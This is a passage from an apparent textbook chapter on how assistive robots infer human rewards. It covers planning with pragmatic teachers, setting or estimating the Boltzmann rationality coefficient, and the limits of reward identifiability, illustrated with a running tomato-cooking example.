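### Planning around a person who knows the reward

The six-step procedure never has the robot act in order to learn, and it assumes the person expects the robot to know θ already. Malik and colleagues remove both limitations by planning over the robot's belief, and their contribution is to make this planning computationally tractable.

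Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already turned the game into a planning problem for a single coordinator. At each step the coordinator picks a robot action and a rule for the person, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". There are |A_H| to the power |Θ| rules. With two ingredients and the option of waiting, the person has three actions, so three recipes give 27 rules and six recipes give 729. The coordinator has to try each rule with every robot action.

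Nearly all of these rules are a waste of time, because the person knows θ and can work out what to do. The solver can work it out too. It plans backwards from the end of the task. A robot plan σ consists of an action a_R now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each thing the person might do. By the time the solver considers σ, it has already computed α(s′; θ, v(a_H)), the value of each follow-up plan under each θ. The person's action values under this plan are therefore

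Q(s, a_H; θ, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α(s′; θ, v(a_H))

A rational person takes the best action, which gives the modified Bellman update:

α(s; θ, σ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over a_H of Q(s, a_H; θ, σ)

The reward here depends only on the state and θ. The robot then picks the plan with the highest average value, Σ_θ b(θ) α(s; θ, σ). Malik and colleagues prove that this plan is still optimal, since the update discards only human choices that a rational person wouldn't make. Discarding them reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

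In the tomato dinner, the robot has four possible plans. With a rational person, their values are:

| Robot's plan | Value if soup | Value if tomato toast |
|---|---|---|
| purée after a chop, toast after a slice | 3 | 2 |
| always toast | 1 | 2 |
| always purée | 3 | 0 |
| toast after a chop, purée after a slice | 1 | 1 |

The first plan is at least as good as the others for either dish, so the solver can drop the rest regardless of the belief.

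For a noisy person, the solver replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the person's choice probabilities, which can be any function of their Q-values. With the Boltzmann rule, this gives the version of Q in which people foresee their own later errors. At β = 1, the first plan is worth 2.76 for soup and 1.76 for toast, which is still better than the other three plans.

With noisy people, the best plan to announce can call for an action that no longer looks best once the person has acted. In the tomato example, suppose the robot starts only 2 per cent sure of soup. The first plan is still the best one to announce, with an average value of 1.78 against 1.71 for always toasting. But after a chop the belief in soup is only 13 per cent, so toasting would then be worth more than puréeing. The plan does better on average because it discourages people who want toast from chopping, and that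 works only if the robot keeps to it. A robot that replans from its current belief at every step would abandon the plan, and people who had learned this would go back to chopping more often. The person also has to know the plan in advance, which is a lot to expect of a stranger.

### How far the faster solver reaches

Malik and colleagues timed both exact solvers on a cooking task with two ingredients:

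| Recipes | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 |

With three recipes, the speed-up is about 3,500-fold, compared with 27-fold for a single step, presumably because each step builds on the plans from the previous one. Adding ingredients increases solving time more than adding recipes. With three ingredients, the modified solver took five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

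This is because the number of plans still grows very quickly with their length. With three actions for each player, there are 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans, before the solver discards any. With four actions, there are over 4 trillion three-step plans. The update removes the extra computation caused by not knowing what the person will do under each θ, but the robot still needs a reply to every sequence of human actions.

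Malik and colleagues applied the same update to two approximate solvers, which can handle larger problems. *Point-based value iteration* computes good plans for only a selection of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour of computation, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The modified version also reached the maximum with six and seven ingredients. *POMCP* searches a tree of possible futures by simulation, and the modified version keeps a running estimate of the person's action values for each θ in every branch. With four recipes and four ingredients, it reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the original, though results varied considerably between runs. AssistanceZero, a later system, combines tree search with neural networks to play much larger assistance games.

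With a solver this fast, Malik and colleagues could also compare people who teach with people who act as if alone. Averaged over the robots, the success rate was above 90 per cent with teaching. Without it, the rate was about 70 per cent for a rational person and 40 per cent for a noisy one. Teaching still helped in a larger experiment with ten kinds of behaviour, which added people who occasionally acted at random and people who favoured waiting. A better solver therefore doesn't make up for human actions that reveal little about the reward.

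The limits of exact planning also shaped the pilot with 12 people. Malik and colleagues had wanted to vary the length of the task, but only POMCP could handle longer tasks, and it did not guarantee a good plan. They therefore kept every task to two steps with three ingredients. The robot moved first, and the person saw its move before choosing. Each participant cooked once with each robot for two, three, four and five recipes. The pragmatic robot clearly did better only with five recipes, and that result comes from 12 meals per robot.

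Participants rated the pragmatic robot higher on fluency, contribution, trust, capability and predictability, and nine of the 12 found it easier to work with. The labels "student" and "observer" may have influenced those ratings. Ten of the participants had a technical background, and all 12 were between 18 and 25. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and suggest that the two-step task may have made teaching unusually easy.

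## Setting or estimating the rationality coefficient

Most of the tomato-dinner beliefs so far have assumed β = 1. The best-response likelihood values chopping at 3 and slicing at 1 for soup, and at 1 and 2 for tomato toast. From even odds, a robot then reaches these beliefs in soup:

| Assumed β | After one chop | After one slice | After 6 chops and 4 slices | After 60 chops and 40 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
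| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.004 | almost 0 |

If someone who wants soup slices the tomatoes by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 3 becomes 99.7 per cent sure that they are making tomato toast. In the last two columns, the person makes the same dish every evening. A soup-maker whose true β is 0.2 chops about six times in ten, so both columns show typical records for that person. A robot that assumes 0.2 is nearly sure of soup after 100 evenings. A robot that assumes 3 wrongly becomes certain of toast, and further evenings make it more certain.

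This happens because a slice shifts the odds more than a chop does. For soup, slicing is 2 units worse than chopping, so at high β one slice divides the odds of soup by about exp(2β). For toast, chopping is only 1 unit worse than slicing, so one chop multiplies the odds of soup by about exp(β). It therefore takes about two chops to offset each slice, but this person makes only 1.5 chops per slice.

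In this example, assuming too low a β only slows the robot's inference. If the person never makes a mistake, the robot needs to observe 21 chops to reach odds of 20 to 1 for soup at β = 0.1, and one chop at β = 3.

### Fixing β by convention

Most designers don't estimate β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that many papers omit β from the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and that others use one hand-picked value for every kind of human behaviour.

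The effect of setting β = 1 depends on the scale of the reward, because choice probabilities depend only on β times the reward. Multiplying every reward in the tomato dinner example by 3 and keeping β = 1 gives the same beliefs as keeping the original rewards and setting β = 3. If a designer scores meals out of 100 instead of out of 3 and leaves β unchanged, the model treats the person as nearly infallible.

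The alternatives to a convention need other information:

| Way of setting β | What the designer needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| one conventional value | a reward scale on which that value is plausible |
| calibration | tasks with a known reward, and an idea of what the person expects the robot to do |
| joint inference with the reward | candidate rewards that include something close to the true one, on a fixed scale |
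| a separate β for each person or state | records of who did what, and for states, several people with the same goal |
| a separate β for each choice | a way to recognise an unreliable choice without knowing the goal |

### Calibrating on a known reward

If the designer can assign the goal, estimating β is mostly counting. Suppose people asked to make soup chop 88 times in 100. With a value gap of 2, the model puts the odds of chopping at exp(2β), so

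β = ln(88/12) / 2 ≈ 1.0

For choices with more options, Ghosal and colleagues pick the β that gives the observed choices the highest probability:

β̂ = argmax over β of Σ_i [ β r(c_i) − log Σ_c exp(β r(c)) ]

Here r is the assigned reward, c_i is the person's i-th choice, and the inner sum runs over the options. At the best β, the average reward the model predicts equals the average the person earned. In the soup trials, this average is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76.

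A hundred choices between two options give only a rough estimate of β, and its precision depends on the gap in reward between the options. The estimate is most precise when β times the gap is about 2.4, where people choose the better option 92 per cent of the time. For someone with β = 1, the 95 per cent interval at that gap is about 0.7 to 1.3. With a gap of 6, the same person chooses the worse option about once in 400 choices, so 100 choices would probably include no mistakes and the maximum-likelihood estimate would be infinite. With a gap of 0.2, choices are close to coin flips and the margin of error grows to about ±2.

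The gap also depends on how people expect the robot to reply. If they expect a random reply, chopping is worth 1.5 and slicing is worth 1 when the goal is soup, so the same 88 chops imply β = 4. Toast trials can separate the two explanations. People with β = 1 who expect the best reply should slice 73 per cent of the time, while people with β = 4 who expect a random reply should slice 88 per cent of the time.

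### Tests of calibration

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. The reward was a vector of four numbers, one for each colour, scaled to length 1. The robot learned from demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot's planned path. A simulated person responded to five queries for each of four known rewards and then to five queries for an unknown one.

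When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, a robot that used a calibrated β lost far less reward than one that used β = 1, and did about as well as one given the true value. The average error in the calibrated β was 0.06 or less for each kind of feedback.

The researchers then simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people discounted the future too steeply, "extremal" people cared mostly about the best moment of a path, and optimists treated good outcomes as more likely than they were. No value of β describes such people exactly. Calibrating β still helped with myopic and extremal people, but not with optimists. For people who were both myopic and extremal, the loss was 0.37 at β = 1, 0.11 with a calibrated β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour.

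This is partly because the best-fitting β for a myopic person was nearly the same whatever the reward, so the calibrated value also worked for the unknown reward. For an optimist, the best-fitting β varied from one reward to another. But a stable β wasn't enough when the person was extremely myopic. The Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well, but many wrong rewards fitted equally well, so the calibrated robot did worse than one that knew about the bias.

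People may also be careful when they compare two finished paths but clumsy when they steer, which is a reason to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. These estimates affect which kind the robot should request. When β was the same for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β. A clumsy demonstrator can do many uninformative things, whereas a comparison has only two options, and the robot can choose an informative pair.

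Ghosal and colleagues distinguished between using β to choose questions and using it to interpret answers. In one simulation, where β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, the right values mattered a great deal for choosing the question. The right values mattered more for interpreting the answer when the robot assumed a β of 10 for every type of feedback but the true values were all 1 or below, with demonstrations the most reliable.

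Seven people then gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons each, across five rewards shown on the screen. Demonstrations ran at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if the person pressed nothing, while comparisons had no time limit. For each reward, the robot used a β calibrated on the other four. The calibrated β did better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes.

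The error bars in that study treat the 35 trials as independent, although they come from only seven people. If the significance tests did the same, the p-values are too small. The researchers also deliberately made demonstrating hard, so the study is better evidence about awkward controls than easy ones.

### Too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β well to guess low, and one of their three supporting propositions concerns mistakes. If the person's choice is worse than the best option by d under the true reward, the model with that reward gives the choice a probability of at most exp(−βd). For a soup-maker who slices, d is 2, so at β = 3 the bound is 0.0025, almost exactly the probability the model gives. When β is high, every mistake therefore counts heavily against the true reward.

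The proofs of the other two propositions don't fully support them. The first proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, but the proof only compares β = 0 with the limit of infinite β. The second is that if the person acts perfectly, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, which would make a low guess harmless with experts. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, a sum that differs between rewards.

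A third dish shows the problem. Suppose that for a tomato tart, sliced tomatoes are worth 3 and chopped ones 0. A perfect cook who wants tomato toast slices every time, and so would a perfect cook who wants the tart. Starting from even odds between toast and tart, ten slices give these beliefs:

| Assumed β | Belief in the tart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| infinite | 0.50 |

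The cook wants toast, but at every finite β the tart has the higher likelihood, and the robot's confidence falls between β = 1 and β = 3. A robot that sees someone slice ten times out of ten, and believes that this person is careless, concludes that a lot must depend on slicing. (The proposition about perfect people does hold in the special case that Hoegerman and Losey described, where the feature totals form a sphere.)

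The robot still infers that slicing is better, so it loses nothing if it only needs that ranking. But if slicing meant extra washing-up that reduced the reward by 2 units, it would be worth doing for the tart and not for the toast. The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues fit this pattern. When the assumed β was too low, the inferred rewards were less accurate, but the robot's behaviour lost hardly any more reward. They attribute this to rewards that differ by a constant and lead to the same behaviour, though exaggerated stakes could also produce this result.

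Bajgar and colleagues also tested their variational method, QVIRL, and found that slightly underestimating β appeared safer overall than overestimating it. They chose four values of β, from nearly random to optimal behaviour, and ran the inference with every pairing of true and assumed value, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They measured how much less probability the learned model gave to the best action than the expert did. With little data, the method did best when the assumed β was below the true one.

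A low β makes each action count for less and keeps the belief closer to the prior, which is useful when a single demonstration would otherwise dominate. But the measure Bajgar and colleagues used concerns predicted actions, so it wouldn't reveal exaggerated stakes. They supply the true β in their main experiments and leave estimating it to later work.

Guessing the rationality coefficient slightly low is reasonable if the robot only needs to know which option the person prefers, but it needs a better estimate if it has to weigh one preference against another.

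### Inferring β along with the reward

The robot can treat β as one more unknown. It keeps a belief over pairs of θ and β and updates it in the usual way:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(a_H | s; θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Summing the joint belief over β gives the belief in each θ. In the tomato dinner, suppose the robot initially considers β = 0.1, 1 and 3 equally likely. One chop raises its belief in soup to 0.75, nearly as high as when it is sure that β = 1. One slice lowers the belief to 0.21, compared with 0.003 when it is sure that β = 3, because a careless cook might slice even when making soup. Calibration can supply the starting belief over β, so the two methods work well together.

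Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, applied joint inference to people steering a mobile robot through zones with different traffic rules. Their β is the temperature, so a low value means an expert. The simulated drivers had one of six levels of expertise and one of up to 20 sets of preferences. When the robot assumed a fixed level of expertise, its regret, a measure of the error in each state's value under the inferred preferences, was about 100 times as large as when it inferred the level. But the researchers always took the fixed level from a different expertise group, so the factor of 100 describes a bad guess, not a typical one. Conversely, a robot that assumed the wrong preferences misjudged people's expertise.

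The robot placed most drivers in the right expertise group after five trips, and its regret was near zero after about ten. When the true preferences and expertise weren't among its candidates, regret was about six times as large. A version that searched over continuous values reduced regret in these cases by a factor of about 2.5, but took four times as long.

They also analysed recordings of six people each steering a robot once through a simulated warehouse, with roads and restricted areas they had drawn themselves. One person took a fairly short route and entered no restricted areas, yet the method gave this person a low expertise rating. It divided the probability between a skilled driver who didn't care about using the roads and a clumsy driver who didn't care about avoiding restricted areas. Nobody had recorded the person's real preferences, so the data can't show which explanation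 was right.

Joint inference is prone to this ambiguity because actions taken for reasons that the candidate rewards omit can look careless. If a cook slices because the chopping board is dirty, and no candidate reward accounts for the board, the estimate of β falls. A falling estimate can therefore also be a sign that the candidates are wrong. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on features that fully capture the person's preferences, and it also assumes that the robot knows how actions change the state. The scale of the reward must also be fixed, which they do by making the candidate weights add up to 1.

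### Differences between people, times and places

When a household has several cooks, some will be better than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) describes a method that estimates how variable each demonstrator's actions are and how far the reward they seem to follow departs from the true one. The method doesn't require prior knowledge of who the experts are. The second estimate can capture a consistent mistake, such as always oversalting the soup, whereas a low β predicts mistakes in every direction.

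People also get better with practice. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a constant β describes someone who is unable to optimise, not someone who is learning. Its model for a repeated choice keeps β constant and lets the person's own estimate of the reward, R̂_t, improve:

P(a_t) ∝ exp(β R̂_t(a_t))

The model requires the total error in R̂_t to grow more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks to zero. A β that rose without limit over time could instead represent a person who explores at first and then settles down. Early mistakes would differ between the two accounts. A newcomer who wrongly believes that a dish needs sliced tomatoes will slice consistently until they learn otherwise, whereas someone with a low β will sometimes slice and sometimes chop. In either case, a β calibrated in the first week will be out of date by the second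 month.

The same person may be careful at the chopping board and clumsy at the stove. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function of the state. Written in terms of reward, the probability of a path ξ is

P(ξ) ∝ exp( Σ_{s in ξ} β(s) R(s) )

Both β(s) and R(s) are weighted sums of features of the state. Only their product appears in the formula, so we can't separate reward from rationality using one person's behaviour. Lerner addresses this by using several people who share a reward but differ in β(s). That isn't enough, because halving the reward at the stove and doubling everyone's β there leaves every probability unchanged. The restriction to weighted sums of features has to rule out such changes, and it can't when each feature only labels a place, such as "at the stove".

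The formula can also favor a worse route because β is low along it. Suppose one route through the kitchen has a total reward of −1 and passes through places where β is 1, while another has a total reward of −3 and passes the stove, where β is 0.1. Weighting by β changes the rewards to −1 and −0.3, so the model predicts that the person will take the worse route two times in three, even though being clumsy at the stove is no reason to go there. Weighting the action values in each state by β(s), as in exp(β(s) Q(s, a)), avoids this because the low β only makes choices at the stove noisier.

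The only evidence for Lerner's version is one grid-world example in which the method recovered the parameters of an artificial agent that followed the model exactly. Lerner acknowledges not having run the main experiments.

### Lowering β for suspect choices

The most fine-grained proposal gives each choice its own β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply it to language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The coefficient is then

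β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two tests, k was 30 and t was 0.4, which makes the formula close to a switch. At D = 0.3, β is 0.95, and at D = 0.5 it is 0.05.

That test used questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with β = 1 answered correctly 1.8 per cent of the time. Other fixed values did about as badly, as one would expect, because lowering β equally for every comparison doesn't change which answer most of the labels favour. A model trained with a separate β for each choice answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before this training.

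The improvement depended on how reliably the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time.

This is hard to transfer to a robot that is still inferring someone's goal. The test questions had correct answers, so the judge could recognise a biased choice without knowing what the person wanted. In the kitchen, slicing is a mistake only if the person wants soup, and the robot is trying to find out whether they do.

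Because β depends on the option the person chose, the probabilities of the options no longer add up to 1. For example, suppose one answer is better by 2 units, and β is 1 if the person chooses it and 0.05 if they choose the other. The two probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.48. The formula works as a way of giving some training examples less weight, but a robot that used it as a likelihood in Bayes' rule would get distorted beliefs.

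A robot could instead lower β when it detects signs of distraction before the choice, such as a ringing phone or a pan boiling over. Then β is the same for every option and the probabilities still add up to 1. In a smaller test by Horter and colleagues, a β that depended only on the question did no better than a fixed one, with 9.4 per cent of answers correct against 9.9 per cent. But every question in that test was meant to trigger a bias, so the question alone did little to show which choices to trust. A kitchen has both calm and hectic moments, and a designer could run the calibration trials in both.

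## What the actions cannot reveal about the reward

Even if a robot had the right likelihood and knew exactly how often a person takes each action in each state, it could not determine every part of that person's reward function. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and reward functions mostly aren't identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) distinguish the ambiguity left by the data from the ambiguity that a use of the reward can tolerate. For example, a robot doesn't need to know which of two rewards is right if it would act the same way under both.

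### Scale

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant k and dividing β by k leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because (β/k) × kQ = βQ. The choices therefore determine only the product of β and the reward.

The designer has to fix the size of the reward by convention to separate β from the reward weights. Suppose a person does a job the ordinary way 15 per cent of the time, a way that scores one unit higher on speed 49 per cent of the time, and a way that scores one unit higher on tidiness 36 per cent of the time. Relative to the ordinary way, the log odds are 1.2 for the fast way and 0.9 for the tidy way, and each equals β times a weight. If the convention is that the two weights form a vector of length 1, then β = √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5, and the weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.6 for tidiness.

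Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, carry out this calculation for two players who each choose by a Boltzmann rule against the other's mix of actions. They write the temperature as τ, which is 1/β. Taking log odds against a reference action gives

Xθ = τy

where y holds the log odds and X holds the differences in expected features between each action and the reference action. Least squares gives the ratio θ/τ, and setting the length of θ to 1 separates the two. They prove that this solution is unique exactly when two conditions hold:

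- X has full column rank, so the actions vary the features independently. If the fast way were always the tidy way too, only the sum of the two weights would show up in the choices.
- Play is not uniform. Equal log odds everywhere give the weights no direction.

Assuming the wrong length for the weight vector adds little error to the estimate of its direction. In a simulated game with 20 actions for each player and eight features, Virk and colleagues assumed lengths from one-tenth to ten times the true length. The error in the direction stayed low across this range, while the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length.

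Their games are zero-sum, and each has a single equilibrium. A cook and a helper share a reward. The log-odds equations would look much the same for them, but a shared-reward game can have several equilibria, as the tomato dinner does for some starting beliefs. Data pooled from two equilibria would not satisfy the equations for either one.

The scale of the reward doesn't matter when a robot serves one person, since the best action for R is also the best action for 10R. It matters when the robot weighs that reward against something else. Suppose two people want different dinners and each picks their own favourite 88 per cent of the time. One of them may care ten times as much but have a rationality parameter one tenth as large. Setting both reward vectors to length 1 assumes that they care equally, which their choices cannot confirm. The same problem arises when the robot has to decide whether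 a question is worth the bother of asking.

### Constants and potentials

Adding the same amount to the value of every option in a state multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the Boltzmann formula. Over several steps, this freedom becomes *potential shaping*. Give each state a number Φ(s), with 0 for a finished task, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

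Along any path, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. Only the starting term, −Φ(s), remains, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This shift is the same for every action in s, so the choice probabilities don't change.

In this invented example, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 20 while the pot is on the stove and 0 otherwise:

| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| put the pot on the stove | 0 | 18 |
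| wait, with the pot on the stove | 0 | −2 |
| turn it into soup and finish | 3 | −17 |

Making soup is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 under the original reward and 18 − 0.9 × 17 = 2.7 under the shaped one. The shaped reward predicts every action as well as the original does, but taken as a description of the person, it would imply that they strongly like putting pots on stoves and strongly dislike soup.

Conversely, reward functions that produce the same behaviour differ only by shaping. The log odds in a state, divided by β, give the differences between its Q-values, so they determine Q up to one unknown constant c(s) per state. The recursion for Q then turns each choice of constants into a reward function, and these functions differ by shaping with Φ = −c. A kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 expected rewards to find, but even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies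 only 9,000 equations. The method in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) has the same unknown constant for continuous movements, so it can rank the movements available in one state exactly but can't compare movements in different states.

A designer can remove the constants by assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes the usual method in economics, which is to fix the reward of one reference action in every state. Suppose waiting is always possible and never changes the state, and the designer sets its reward to zero. Shaping would add (γ − 1)Φ(s) to the reward for waiting, so Φ(s) must be zero everywhere, which rules out the shaped table above. But if the person finds each moment of waiting mildly unpleasant, at −0.1, this assumption raises the inferred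 reward for the action that finishes the meal by 1 and for every other action except waiting by 0.1.

Some uses of the reward don't need the convention. For a person who follows the soft Bellman equation, van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the choice probability can stand in for the reward. A soup-maker who chops 88 per cent of the time gets −0.13 for chopping and −2.13 for slicing, which differ by 2, as they should. This substitute gives the right difference in value between any two plans, because shaping shifts both values by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state.

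Restricting what the reward can depend on also helps, though how much it helps depends on the kitchen. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the state. Behaviour determines these up to a constant unless some non-constant potential has the same expected next value whichever action the person takes. The time on the clock is one such potential, because it advances at the same rate whether the person chops or slices. Their actions therefore can't reveal whether they prefer seven o'clock to six.

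Actions also cannot reveal the reward in states the person never visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for very general state and action spaces, that the rewards consistent with a person's behaviour differ by shaping and by arbitrary changes to whatever that behaviour never reaches. In theory, a Boltzmann-rational person eventually tries every action, but the robot may have to act long before it observes a very bad one.

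### Rewards that depend on the outcome

Often the reward depends on how an action turns out. In the earlier stock example, home-made stock is worth 3 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, with even chances. Only the average, 1, enters the person's Q-value. Rewards of 11 and −9, or of 1 and 1, have the same average and so lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for a change that moves reward among the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward fixed. Outcomes that can't happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything.

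Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when β is known, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy if and only if a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The same holds if the person follows the soft Bellman equation.

They also prove that this ambiguity is harmless if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, because every reward function consistent with the policy then ranks all possible plans in the same order. A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which preserves the order too. This result about β assumes that the robot considers every possible reward function. The robot that mistook a careful toast-maker for a tart-maker had only one version of the toast reward on its list, so it couldn't compensate for a wrong β by choosing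 a version with larger rewards.

A perfect soup-maker always chops, whether slicing is worse by 2 units or 200, so their actions don't reveal the size of the gap. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the very smallest problems, knowing all the best actions in every state doesn't determine how the remaining plans rank. A noisy person reveals the size of the gap by how often they slip. But this inference depends on the exact shape of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues warn. If the slips have some cause other than small differences in value, the robot will still infer a gap from them, but of the wrong size.

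### What the robot's best reply hides

These theorems describe one person acting in a fixed environment. A team adds another ambiguity, because the best-response likelihood uses only the highest value of each human action across the robot's replies. For someone who wants soup, chopping is worth 3 if the robot purées and 0 if it toasts. If that 0 were any other number up to 3, the maximum would still be 3 and the person would chop exactly as often. One number in each row for each dish can vary this way, so four of the eight values in the tomato table can change without affecting what the person does.

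So the robot doesn't learn what its own mistakes cost, and it needs to know that whenever it is unsure of the dish. Write v for the value to a soup-maker of a chop followed by toast. After a chop, puréeing is the better choice if the belief in soup is above 1/(4 − v):

| v | Puréeing is better if the belief in soup is above |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.9 | 0.91 |

If the robot starts with even odds, seeing the person chop once raises its belief in soup to 0.77. It then purées if v is 0 and toasts if v is 2.9, and nothing the person does before the reply is evidence about which value is right. In practice, the robot takes v from its list of candidate rewards. That is a good source if the designer thought about v, but the data will never correct the value.

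The other likelihoods leave different things open. For a person who wants soup:

| What the person expects | What their choices determine | What their choices leave open |
|---|---|---|
| the best reply | the best outcome after a chop is 2 better than the best after a slice | how bad the worse replies are |
| the action they have just seen | chopping is 2 better if the robot purées and 1 worse if it toasts | whether puréeing or toasting is better |
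| a random reply | chopping is 0.5 better on average | which reply makes it better |

The middle row, where people respond to what the robot is already doing, may be the most awkward case. Adding the same amount to both values for puréeing cancels in the formula, so from those responses alone the robot can learn to predict in detail how the person will respond to each of its actions without learning anything about which action to take. Anything it does learn about which action to take comes from the structure of the candidate reward functions. For example, if soup-makers gain from puréed tomatoes under every candidate, recognising a soup-maker is enough for the robot to know that puréeing would help.

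A person's response to a mistake shows which remedy they prefer, but not how much they minded the mistake. Someone faced with unwanted toast may scrape it into the bin or make croutons, and both options start from the state in which the toast exists. How much they minded the toast is the difference in value between that state and one without it. If the person can interrupt the robot, their choice also provides evidence about this difference, because letting the robot carry on is then one of their options and its value enters the likelihood.

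None of this affects a robot that already knows the dish and never makes mistakes, because it always chooses the best reply and doesn't use the values of the others.

### When the way of choosing is unknown too

Everything so far assumes the Boltzmann rule. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what the robot could learn if it had to infer both the rule and the reward. They call the rule a *planner*, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The robot knows the person's policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

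Any reward function at all belongs to such a pair, because some planner ignores its input and always returns π. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The planner that ignores its input, with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- A planner that takes whatever earns most at once, with a reward of 1 for each thing the person actually does and 0 for everything else. The person wanted every single thing they did.
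- A planner that takes whatever earns *least* at once, with a reward of −1 for each thing the person does. The person always does what they least want.

The true planner p applied to the true reward R also gives the same policy as −p applied to −R, where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before passing it to p. For a single Boltzmann choice, this is the scale ambiguity with k = −1. In the tomato dinner, someone who chops 88 per cent of the time may want soup and have β = 1, or may want tomato toast and have β = −2, which makes them favour the worse action.

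Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the reward. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward takes one short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each of the three constructed pairs adds only a short instruction to the policy, so all three are about as simple as a pair producing that policy can be. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the true pair, since it only adds two minus signs. These steps hold in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly.

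The remaining step is the conjecture that the true pair is noticeably more complex than the constructed ones. A pair that matches our judgement of a person has to record which of their actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. People from different cultures disagree about this, and one person may answer differently when the questions are reordered, so the policy can't contain all of this information.

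One could object that the same construction would undermine physics, yet simplicity seems to work well enough in physics. The history of the universe also splits into a "law" that lists everything that ever happened and an empty set of starting conditions. That list may be short only because the shortest way to write it down uses the real laws, and the shortest description of a person's policy may likewise contain their real reward. This is a fair reply to the three constructed pairs, but it doesn't apply to the reversed pair, which has all the structure of the true one.

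The reversed pair is also the dangerous one, since a robot that accepted it would work against the person. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and believe from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his betting that he has the better hand.

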